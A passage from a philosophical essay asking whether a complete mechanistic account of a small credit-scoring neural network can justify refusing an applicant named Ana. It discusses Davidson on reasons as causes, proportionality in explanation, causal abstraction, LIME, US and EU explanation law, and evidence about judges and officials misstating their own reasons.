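Davidson argues that this account is incomplete, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose the officer believes that missed payments are a bad sign and wants to avoid bad loans, but also wants to go home and knows that a refusal takes less paperwork. The officer then has two reasons to refuse Ana. If the officer refused her only to get home, Davidson says, that was the reason because only the wish to get home caused the refusal,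 even though the worry about bad loans was also present. Without causation, he says, we can't account for the "because" in "she did it because she wanted to get home".

Speaks (2004) observes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the main support for Davidson's view that reasons are causes is that there seems to be no real alternative. A critic can therefore resist the view by supplying one. Singh presents Anscombe as doing so, since she holds that reasons give their own kind of explanation, which doesn't reduce to an ordinary causal one. Davidson's view also has a known gap. He later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't let go for a reason, or even on purpose. A desire and belief must cause an action in the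 right way, and it is hard to say what that way is.

If Davidson is right that reasons can be causes, a complete causal account of the officer might well include the officer's motivating reason, so an argument against mechanism shouldn't rest on the claim that reasons are never causes. But his view doesn't make a motivating reason a justification. He says an agent's reason shows that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view, and calls this a "somewhat anaemic" sense of justifying. One of his examples is a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint.

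### The argument in five steps

The case against mechanism can do without Anscombe's view that reasons are not causes.

1. When Ana asks "why me?", she is asking for a justification of the refusal.
2. A justification cites normative reasons.
3. A complete mechanistic account states only what caused what.
4. No statement of what caused what says, by itself, what counts in favour of what.
5. So the complete mechanistic account does not answer Ana.

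The first premise isn't true of everyone who asks. Some want only a cause or advice on what to change, and the account can help with both. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, claim that a justification is what really matters to the subjects of automated decisions. They support this mainly with analogies, such as a parent who asks a child to explain throwing a rock at a window and does not want to hear how the child's arm moved. The point about parents is fair, but it doesn't show what applicants want. The conclusion therefore holds only for people who want a justification. Someone can also start to want one partway through a conversation, when she hears that her years at her address made the difference and asks why they should.

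The second premise is broad enough if "normative reasons" includes considerations about procedures and entitlements as well as facts about the applicant. If a bank had drawn lots for its last loan, it could defend the result by saying that everyone had the same chance, or that it has no duty to lend to anybody. Neither answer cites anything about Ana that counts against lending to her, but both are claims about what is fair or permissible, and nobody could establish them by adding up activations.

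### What the system represents

Defenders of interpretability will object that the third premise understates what a mechanistic account can include. For a large model, the account might show that one feature represents a recent move, that another represents likely default, and that the first strengthens the second. It might also show that the system as a whole works to keep losses down. This would describe what the model represents and aims at, much as a description from the intentional stance does, but with evidence from inside the model.

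This objection is right, and the premise should say that the account states what caused what, including what the system represents and aims at. The argument still holds, because a description of someone's aims and beliefs can be complete without justifying what they did. Babic and colleagues describe a man called John who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He can't be bothered to see his doctor, so he gives blood, knowing that the service will test it. We know exactly why he did it, but we also know that he shouldn't have, because his doctor could have tested him without putting transfusion recipients at risk.

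The richer account helps Ana because she can learn from it which consideration the bank would have to defend. But a recent move isn't a sign of default just because a feature represents it as one.

### Whether some natural facts are reasons

Many people would accept the fourth premise because they think values do not follow from facts, a view Babic and colleagues also state. Ethical naturalists disagree because they hold that some natural facts, the kind that science and ordinary observation can establish, are normative facts.

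The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple desire-based theory of reasons that a naturalist could use, because it relies only on plain facts about what someone wants and what would get it for them. On this theory, a reason for you to do something is a fact that helps explain why doing it would get you something you want. If Ronnie likes dancing, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go. Similarly, if the bank wants to avoid losses and Ana is likely to default, her likely default is a reason for the bank to refuse her.

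If some theory of this kind is true, a full description of the world would include whatever fact makes the refusal justified or unjustified, but a complete mechanistic account describes only a network. Suppose a bank in one town trained Ana's network and a bank in a second town bought a copy. Among borrowers with a missed payment in the first town, 30% of recent movers default, compared with 10% of settled borrowers. In the second town, the rate is 10% for both groups. An applicant with Ana's form scores −2 in either town, and the complete mechanistic accounts are identical. Yet only the first bank can cite a higher default rate among recent movers.

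So what counts in favour of refusing her differs, even though the mechanism is the same. A naturalist can accept this too. The fourth premise therefore requires only that values don't follow from facts about this network alone, which is much weaker than the claim that values never follow from facts.

A naturalist could respond by adding the repayment figures to the account, along with every other fact about the town. Ana could then check whether the risk was real. However, it would no longer be an account of the network, and she might still read the fact that justifies the refusal without recognising that it does, just as a person can know that a glass contains H₂O without knowing that it contains water.

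The desire-based theory would also give Ana a limited kind of reason, by showing that the bank had a reason to refuse her given what it wants. She could accept this and still ask why the bank's wish to avoid losses should outweigh her need for a loan, or whether the bank may pursue that wish by penalising people who move. Desire-based theories have long faced a similar question about whether people with the wrong desires have any reason to do what morality requires.

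### Taylor's turn to outcomes

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor reaches a related conclusion by asking what people want explanations for. She lists checking a decision for fairness, keeping some control over one's own life, and judging whether a system is likely to harm society. Naming a factor that made a difference often isn't enough for these purposes. For example, a mortgage applicant might hear that she was turned down because she had no long-term loan history. It would matter to her whether the lender uses loan history because it shows that people handle credit responsibly, or only because it correlates with wealth.

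Taylor argues that, to find out, the applicant needs a "reason explanation", which gives the agent's own motivations. An automated system may have no motivations, and she compares asking it for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company's reasons could be given instead, but companies often conceal them. She adds that a right to such explanations would require far more openness than anyone ever asked of bank managers.

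Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions mainly by their outcomes. In 2020, an automated calculation replaced final exams for many British school students, and students from underperforming schools got lower grades because the calculation took their schools' expected performance into account. Her approach would let someone object to that pattern without knowing anything more about the algorithm. She admits it is unclear how well attention to outcomes would serve the purposes she began with.

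An audit might show that the bank turns away too many tenants. That could support a complaint by Ana, but it wouldn't tell her what to change before applying again.

Outcomes also need interpreting. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as White ones. The White patients may be sicker, which wouldn't undermine the policy. Or the hospital's measure may miss sickness in Black patients, which might well undermine it. The refusal rates would be the same either way. Outcomes, like weights, are facts, and somebody still has to argue that a pattern in them is unfair.

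Taylor says that the mortgage applicant wants "the justification and motivation" for the factor that made the difference, as if these came together. But the loan officer's motivation differed from the justification, and a lender's can too. If the applicant wants a justification, it doesn't matter that the system has no motives.

### Whether the model has reasons of its own

The five-step argument doesn't depend on whether models act for reasons. If they do, in as full a sense as people, and Davidson is right about how reasons work, a complete mechanistic account of the model might include its motivating reasons. Ana would then know what moved the model, as we know what moved Othello and John, but she would still have to ask whether it was a good reason for refusing her.

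Even if the network has no reasons of its own, there are still considerations for and against refusing Ana, because a normative reason can exist without anyone acting on it. An approaching train is a good reason for the barrier at a level crossing to be down, even though the barrier can't act for reasons. The railway can cite the train to a waiting driver without claiming that the barrier considered it. A bank can defend a refusal in the same way if there were good reasons for it.

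### Justified without being explained

Babic and colleagues build on this separation. They argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials and regulators give them good grounds for using it.

The paper's main analogy comes from American appeal courts. An appeal judge generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made a legal error and whether the stated reasons are sound. She doesn't try to discover what caused the trial judge's decision, even if she suspects that the judge, a former prosecutor, is biased toward the police. A footnote gives an exception. Evidence of a bribe would matter, so what caused a decision can sometimes affect whether its justification stands.

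They also describe the reverse case, a model that everyone understands but nobody could justify. It allocates donated organs using simple, widely accepted factors, but it also marks patients down for driving a red sports car. Learning about the car would make people trust the model less. Ana may feel the same about her years at the address, although those could at least be relevant.

To show what a justification involves, Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 people for a kidney. The first 50 are White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the last 50 are Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in place 57. Anyone defending his place would have to discuss need, the chance that a transplant would succeed, the years of life it would add, and the principle that race should play no part. It is hard to see how that defence could succeed. If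 coin tosses had produced the same queue, one might defend the procedure instead, though they doubt that this is normally an acceptable way to allocate organs. None of this discussion requires knowledge of the model's parts. Babic and colleagues also think that people, not machines, should do this reasoning, because descriptive facts alone don't determine which ethical principle should take priority.

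This is the strongest version of the view that only a justification is enough, and it fits Ana's case well. But Babic and colleagues allow a justification to concern a pattern of outcomes or a process, and Ana is asking about one refusal. The bank might show that counting years at an address reduces its losses and lets it lend to more people at lower rates. That would be a good reason to have the rule, and fairness to other applicants would be some reason to apply it to her. But if Ana has never defaulted on a loan and moved only to be nearer her work, she can accept all this and still think the bank should have made an exception. The bank would then have to defend its refusal to make exceptions, perhaps because checking every applicant's story would cost too much or would favour people who tell persuasive ones.

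## How much detail an explanation should have

Before Ana can dispute the bank's defence of its rule, she needs to know which facts the refusal depended on. The complete mechanistic account includes these facts but doesn't separate them from the ones that made no difference. Philosophers of science have long tried to say how to separate them, and courts and regulators have had to decide how much detail an applicant should get.

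### True stories that explain nothing

In 1971 the philosopher Wesley Salmon described a man, John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so we can deduce from a true generalisation and a true fact about Jones that he won't become pregnant. On the leading theory of the time, Carl Hempel's, a deduction of this kind was an explanation. But the pills explain nothing, because Jones wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. Salmon proposed that an explanatory factor must change the probability of the outcome, and the pills fail this test:

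$$P(\text{pregnant}\mid\text{man who takes the pills})=P(\text{pregnant}\mid\text{man})=0$$

Ana's bank could make the same mistake. Suppose Carl applies with an income of 33, no missed payments and one year at his address. Unit 1 is 3, unit 2 is 0, and the bank refuses him with a score of 3. It could truthfully tell him, "We refuse everyone with an income of 33 and one year at their address." Carl might then stay in a flat he dislikes, even though the bank would refuse him at that income however long he stayed. The complete account of his refusal includes his one year, the weight of −2 that multiplies it, and the resulting −2, which unit 2 replaces with zero.

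That last step, replacing a negative number with zero, made no difference to Ana. Both of her units were positive, so she would still have scored −2 without it. Without that step, Carl would have scored 3 − (−2) = 5 and got his loan. The irrelevant parts of the network therefore differ from one applicant to another. A defender of mechanistic explanation can fairly reply that Carl could find this out from the eleven numbers by changing his inputs and recalculating. With a network this small, he has all the facts and only needs someone to pick out the ones that mattered.

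### Scarlet or red

An explanation can include only relevant facts and still describe them too finely or too coarsely. Hilary Putnam gave a well-known example of too much detail in the 1970s. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A rigid cube slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, we could calculate this from the positions of all the particles in the cube and the board. Putnam thought such a calculation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because what matters is the shape and rigidity of the objects, whatever their particles are doing.

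Stephen Yablo developed a similar idea in his 1992 paper *Mental Causation*. He imagined a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck only at red things. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle and she pecks. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, since she would have pecked at crimson too. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since she wouldn't have pecked at blue. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect when, roughly, it includes enough detail to bring about the effect and no more.

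We can test explanations of Ana's refusal this way, holding her one missed payment and one year at her address fixed.

| "The bank refused her because of..." | Is this enough for a refusal? | Is it too detailed? |
|---|---|---|
| an income of 36 | Yes | Yes, the bank would also have refused her at 41 |
| an income below 43 | Yes | No |
| an income below 60 | No, the bank would have approved her at 50 | No |
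| something in her file | No, everyone has something in their file | No |

"An income below 43" is the best of these. It is less precise about Ana than "an income of 36", but she learns more about the decision from it because she can work out that a raise to 40 wouldn't have helped.

Elliott Sober objected to Putnam that the detailed explanation still explains. It may contain more than we want to know, but that is a fact about our interests. His objection seems right but incomplete. The calculation for an income of 36 shows why Ana's score came out at −2, but it doesn't show where the refusals stop.

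Proportionality can also favour useless explanations. If we let all three of Ana's inputs vary, the condition that fits refusals exactly is "a score below 5". That is enough for a refusal and has no unnecessary detail, but she learns almost nothing from it. In a larger model, the exact condition might not have a name. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, warns that even if researchers learned which properties of the world each part of a network tracked, those properties would very likely be complex enough to look arbitrary. A bank would then have to choose between an exact condition that Ana couldn't use and a familiar one that was only roughly right.

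### Changing the weights without changing the decisions

Suppose an engineer doubles the weights going into unit 2 and halves the weight coming out of it:

$$\text{unit 2}=\max(0,\;20m-4y),\qquad \text{score}=\text{unit 1}-\tfrac12\,\text{unit 2}$$

Ana's unit 2 is now 16 instead of 8, but half of 16 is 8, so her score is still −2. Every other applicant's score also stays the same, because doubling a number before replacing negatives with zero gives the same result as doubling it afterwards. The engineer could have used any positive factor, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same decisions.

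The weights do matter. If the engineer changed only the outgoing weight, from −1 to −⅛, Ana would score 6 − 1 = 5 and get her loan. Likewise, Sophie wouldn't have pecked if the triangle had been blue instead of scarlet. But her peck depended on the triangle being red, and scarlet was one way of being red. Similarly, Ana's refusal depended on how much a missed payment and a year at her address changed her score, and the original weights were one way of fixing those amounts. In both networks, multiplying the weights along each path gives ten points off for a missed payment and two back for a year.

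Someone who compared only the activations might think the second network treated Ana's missed payment twice as harshly. But an engineer who wants to edit the network needs the individual weights, because changing one without the other would change people's scores.

### Who chooses the alternatives

James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* gives a general account of difference-making, in which one variable causes another if changing the first, without interfering with the second by some other route, would change the second in at least some circumstances. A good explanation lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward later used this idea to explain why proportionality matters. "Because she earned 36" wrongly suggests that earning 37 might have helped, whereas "because she earned less than 43" shows which changes in income would have changed the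 decision.

Laura Franklin-Hall objected in 2016 that this works only if somebody has already chosen the right variables. Suppose we describe Sophie's triangle with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and one shade of blue. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at the blue, so every change in the variable changes what she does. "Scarlet" then seems to meet Woodward's standard as well as "red" does. The bank could do the same to Ana by writing, "You earn 36. If you had earned 50, we would have approved you." Both sentences are true, but they leave out every income between 36 and 50, including the one that matters most to Ana, the lowest income the bank would have approved.

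If a variable must cover all the possibilities, the best-fitting description may be too broad. If Sophie also pecks whenever somebody scatters grain, "there was something red or there was grain" fits her pecking better than "there was something red". The equivalent for Ana is "your score was below 5".

Thomas Blanchard replied in 2020 that Woodward's approach can explain why we prefer something in between. An explanation is supposed to identify changes that would have altered the outcome, and moderately general explanations do this best. "36 rather than 50" leaves out smaller raises that would have been enough, and "a score below 5" doesn't identify anything Ana could change. This reply works fairly well for loan decisions, but Blanchard concedes part of Franklin-Hall's point by relying on what explanations are for as well as on what causes what. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because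 the bank's form accepts any income and, given the rest of Ana's file, the decision changes at 43 regardless of what anyone wants to know.

### Testing a coarse description against the network

A short description also has to be true of the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that complete explanations of complicated causal systems would be burdensome, and that people usually shorten them by citing the causes closest to the outcome. For Ana, the closest cause is her low score, so this shortcut doesn't help. Researchers who study neural networks can instead change any part of a network and see what happens. This lets them test whether a simpler causal model is a faithful summary of the network, a relationship called causal abstraction.

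1. Write down the simple model. For Ana's bank, it could have two internal variables, "income to spare" and "missed payments not offset by a settled address". It grants the loan if the first exceeds the second by at least 5.
2. Match each variable to some part of the network, here unit 1 and unit 2, and state how to translate activations into values of the variable.
3. Take two applicants, such as Ana and Ben. In the simple model, give Ana Ben's value for the second variable and leave the first alone. The model now predicts 6 − 0 = 6, a loan.
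4. Make the corresponding change in the network. Run it on Ana's form, but overwrite unit 2 with the activation it had for Ben.
5. Check whether the two results agree, then repeat this for other pairs of applicants and for the other variable.

In this case the results always agree. They also agree for the network with the rescaled weights, as long as the translation halves the activation of unit 2.

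The test requires more than correct outputs. The four-unit network from the discussion of Marr gives every applicant the right score, but no single unit in it corresponds to the second variable. Suppose a researcher matches that variable to unit $B$, whose value is ten times the number of missed payments. Ana and Ben have missed one payment each, so overwriting Ana's $B$ with Ben's changes nothing. The network still refuses her, although the simple model predicts a loan, so the proposed match fails. But if the researcher overwrites $B$, $C$ and $D$ together, Ana's score becomes 6 − 10 + 10 − 0 = 6, as predicted.

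The test's result depends on how the researcher matches the algorithm's variables to the network. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the match can be as complicated as you like. Passing the test is therefore informative only if the match is reasonably simple, and it isn't obvious how simple it has to be.

The test also doesn't determine how much detail to give Ana. A network is a faithful summary of itself, so the eleven numbers would pass too. The test can rule out false summaries, but somebody still has to choose among the true ones. The test is most useful for checking the bank's claims about what happens inside its model, such as a claim that the model doesn't sort people into categories like "foolhardy".

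### When a simplification misleads

Many of the explanations that companies can offer today are not faithful summaries in this sense. The method LIME, for example, explains a complex model's decision by fitting a simple linear equation to the model's behaviour on similar cases. Critics object that the equation uses a different procedure from the model and sometimes gives different answers, so it rationalises the decision rather than explaining it. Fleisher replies that scientists constantly use idealised models, which misrepresent what they describe but still give people a genuine understanding of it. An explanation therefore needn't follow the same steps as the model or match it perfectly.

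For applicants close to Ana, a linear equation describes her network exactly:

$$\text{score}\approx I-10m+2y-30$$

It correctly gives her −2, and correctly implies that she would have got the loan with an income of 43, with four and a half years at her address, or with no missed payments. It is wrong about how the network works, since it omits the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, but it gives the right answer to "why refused rather than approved?", which supports Fleisher.

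Suppose that Ana keeps the equation and uses it to plan. In two years, her missed payment will no longer count and she will have lived at her address for three years. She would like to work shorter hours, which would reduce her income to 33. The equation gives her a score of 33 + 6 − 30 = 9, so she cuts her hours and applies again. The step that the equation omits was irrelevant to her first refusal, but this time it lowers the network's score to 3, and the bank refuses her.

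A simplification misleads when the omitted detail would change the answer to a question the listener later asks. Scientists who use an idealised model usually know roughly where it stops working, but Ana won't know this about the equation unless the bank tells her that it holds only for people who have missed a payment and haven't lived at an address long enough to offset it.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that a right to explanation is feasible only when the model itself is interpretable. He argues that explanations produced after the fact for complex models only approximate them, may create misplaced trust, and are too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions. His argument is a good reason not to rely on a linear equation alone, but it goes too far if it covers every explanation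 of a complex model. The bank can run the actual model, however complex, and establish without approximation that Ana would have got the loan with an income of 43.

### What American lenders must say

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. So "your score was below 5" would not be enough for Ana, although it is true and perfectly proportional (it fits every refusal exactly).

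The official commentary on the regulation also suggests how a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. This method contrasts the applicant with a particular group, and it works well when each factor earns its own points. In Ana's network, unit 2 combines missed payments with years at an address, so the method doesn't determine which of them to cite.

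The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible, issued two circulars about how these rules apply to complex models. In 2022 it advised that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders shouldn't pick the closest item from the official sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit because of what they had bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

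The circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw much more easily than it can change a regulation. It withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025, so anyone relying on the circulars should check whether they are still in effect. The duty to give specific principal reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on either circular.

### What European law requires

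*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment in the dispute over the €10 phone contract. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court noted that the word used for "meaningful" has different senses in different language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Spanish importance, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court decided that these meanings complement one another.

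An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had recommended giving the customer much more detail: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check the accuracy of this information, the company would also have had to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

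The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that the judges in Vienna could find it enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. "With an income of 43, you would have been approved" is an explanation of this kind.

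The court objected to the form of the information, and an applicant who could read the formula might still learn a great deal from it. The court also didn't clearly require a justification. It cited guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to convey the rationale behind a decision "or the criteria relied on". A bank could argue that it had complied by telling Ana about her income, her missed payment and her move, without defending its use of them.

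The case also illustrates a danger of short explanations, since the company's was simple but there were clear signs that it was false. The company had told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. But according to the court in Vienna, the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that, if the two results did differ, the company would have to explain why. When a company claims that the relevant information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An official can therefore examine details that wouldn't help the applicant or that she isn't allowed to see.

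Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used an AI system. Douglas reports that these must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) contrast this explicit right with the GDPR, which they read as mainly granting rights to information. The contrast is narrower if one follows the Court of Justice, which described the GDPR provision in its February 2025 judgment as "a genuine right to an explanation". Article 86 could still help people whom the GDPR provision doesn't cover, because it isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing.

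It is less clear when people can use this right. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stresses that this general date still stands. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only some of the rules. It didn't amend Article 86, so formally the right has applied since August. But the right covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. A bank could reply to a request today that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk, and it isn't certain how a court would respond.

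Even after that date, the Act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. If Ana's bank doesn't change its network, she may never have a claim under Article 86. Her right under the GDPR already applies if the network determines the decision.

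## An official whose brain is completely known

Felix is a loan officer at a bank that doesn't use a network. He refuses Ana shortly before lunch on a Tuesday. Her form is the same as before. He tells her that people who have just moved are a bad risk.

Suppose neuroscientists with perfect methods give Ana a record of every neural event in Felix's brain from the moment he opened her file to the moment he refused her. A list of which cells fired would leave her in the same position as Jonas and Kording with their recordings of the microprocessor, so the record also includes a correct account of what each pattern of activity represents. The neuroscientists can also rerun the episode in a simulation of Felix's brain with one thing changed. When they change Ana's file to show five years at her address, as Ben's does, the simulated Felix approves her. When they delete her missed payment instead,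 he still refuses her.

Ana now knows as much about Felix's decision as the complete mechanistic account told her about the network's.

| What Ana might ask Felix | Does the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did you read my whole file? | Yes |
| Was it really the move that decided it? | Yes |
| Do people who move default more often? | No, it shows only that he thinks they do |
| Is it fair to hold a move against me? | No, though it shows whether he wondered |
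| Will you look at my case again? | No |

The first two answers are worth having, because applicants normally have to take an official's word for them. A defender of mechanism could also say that the table's next two entries are too harsh. If Felix had thought the matter through, the record would contain his whole argument, including any default rates he had seen and why he considered it fair to act on them, and Ana could read it without asking him. But she would still have to check the figures and judge the argument as if he had put it in a letter, because the record would show a bad argument as clearly as a good one.

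The last question is different because Felix hasn't yet decided whether to look again. Perhaps the scientists could predict his decision, but Ana is asking him to make it, preferably after he has heard why she moved.

### Scanning a council

Zerilli gives the similar case of a local council that votes to ban buildings above a certain height. To explain the decision, the council could scan every member's brain at the crucial moments before the vote, or it could state the two or three considerations that influenced most members, such as a wish to protect the area's recreational facilities. He thinks the second would be much easier and much more useful. A resident who had hoped to add a storey to her house would probably agree.

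The comparison is a little unfair because he describes the scans only as detailed images of brain states, with nobody to interpret them. Interpreted scans might show something the resident would certainly want to know, such as that four of the nine members cared about recreation, three wanted to annoy a developer and two weren't listening.

Even so, the scans wouldn't reveal the council's reason, because its nine members each have their own motives. The council's reason is the one it puts on record, which residents can challenge. Likewise, if Ana wants to know why the bank counts years at an address, scanning everyone on its credit committee might show how the rule came about, but not which argument for it the bank is prepared to defend.

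### When the brain does matter

Zerilli accepts that facts about the brain or the machinery sometimes matter to whether an action was justified, but considers such cases exceptional. A brain tumour is the clearest example. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a man who developed a sexual interest in children while a tumour was growing at the front of his brain. The interest disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour and returned when it grew back.

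Suppose Ana's record shows that a tumour had made Felix unable to approve anybody that day. His remark about movers would then be sincere but irrelevant, since he would have refused her anyway. She should get a fresh decision from someone else, but not necessarily the loan, because a healthy officer might find a good reason in the same file to refuse her.

A prejudice that Felix doesn't know he has would matter in a similar way. Suppose Ana has a foreign surname, and the simulated Felix approves her when the scientists replace it with a local one. He may honestly believe he never noticed her name. The record would give her grounds for a discrimination complaint that nothing he said could have given her.

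In these cases the brain facts matter because they show whether the consideration Felix cited actually influenced his decision and whether he was fit to decide. They aren't themselves considerations for or against lending to Ana.

Such facts would also be more useful with Felix than with a network. To test whether a surname affected a network's decision, the bank can change the surname and run the same application again. It can't do that with Felix, because he would remember the file. It could send him a hundred made-up files with different surnames and look for a pattern, but a pattern wouldn't prove that the surname made the difference in Ana's case. To prove that, somebody would need to know what happened in his brain on Tuesday.

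### Parole decisions before lunch

Tiredness is harder to assess than a tumour. A famous study of it, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges presided over two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most of the rulings were about parole, and the rest about matters such as removing a tracking device. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions.

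At the start of a session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. The downward trend remained when the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms and the availability of a rehabilitation programme. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then tend to leave things as they are. Refusing seemed to take less effort. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average, with written verdicts averaging 47 words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable ones. But the researchers did not directly measure tiredness or hunger.

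They also surveyed board members, who were unaware of the pattern. If the effect is real, a judge asked to explain a refusal wouldn't have mentioned the time since the last meal.

Taken at face value, the figures would make "why me?" a very hard question for a prisoner whose case came last. Suppose the cases at the beginning and end of a session were alike and tiredness caused the whole drop. Out of 100 prisoners whom the judge heard last and refused, about 65 would have succeeded if they had gone first, and about 35 would have failed anyway. A prisoner couldn't learn from the statistics which group he was in, but he could find out from a complete record of the judge's brain if the decision could be rerun with his case heard first.

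However, there are good reasons not to take the figures at face value. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, collected another 227 decisions and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff. They learned that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and succeeded only 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend persists after adjusting for lawyers, but they did not report whether it was still as large.

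*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) points out that omission and offers another explanation. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires and decides every case correctly. The judge works in sessions of about an hour, and when the next case looks too long to finish, she takes her break first. Favourable rulings take longer, so she is more likely to leave them until after the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that deserve a favourable ruling would still fit, compared with 46% of the others. The simulated judge's approval rate therefore drops steeply before each break and jumps after it, although no prisoner's result depends on when she hears the case.

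This doesn't explain everything, since the simulated rate starts at about 45%, well below the real one. The simulation also assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, whereas Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew no details of it in advance. Without that assumption, Glöckner could produce only a much smaller drop of roughly 15%, which arose because the original study left out the last 5% of cases in each session.

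Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, found a "similar, though weaker" pattern in new data from the same setting. They tested both criticisms and concluded that neither lawyers nor session planning was likely to be the main explanation. Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2011 study, so this isn't an independent check. A modest effect of case order on judges is plausible, but the fall from 65% to nearly zero isn't a reliable measure of its size.

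The doubts matter because the study has become a standard argument for automation. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, describes how writers on AI in law cite it to answer worries about biased algorithms. If judges keep people in prison because they haven't eaten lunch, almost any software looks like an improvement. He objects that this use of the study makes the courts seem worse than the evidence shows and so skews the comparison between the risks and benefits of automation.

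### People who misstate their own reasons

There is better evidence that people can be wrong about why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked them why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. Nearly all of them denied that it could have affected them.

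Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in a 2005 study of what they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, some justified the choice by pointing to details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

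So Felix could sincerely tell Ana that her move decided the matter and be mistaken. These experiments don't show how often officials get their own reasons wrong, though. Very little depended on the choices, and the shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair of stockings, so anything they said about quality had to be wrong. A loan officer chooses between applicants who differ and may have to put his reasons in writing.

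A reason may also justify a decision that it played no part in. In common-law systems, a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent to support it. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) cites this as an example of how stated reasons can conceal real ones. The example is fair, but if the precedent is sound, the losing party has received a proper legal justification, even though a scan would show that the judge found it after deciding.

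### The parity argument

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people should not demand too much transparency from machines, because human decisions are opaque too. An official's reasons may leave out or misdescribe what moved him, yet people accept them without asking about his neurons. A judge can say how much importance she gave to each factor in sentencing, but not how her brain arrived at those priorities. They conclude that people should not insist on seeing a network's inner workings either, and that the transparency required should depend on how much is at stake in the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

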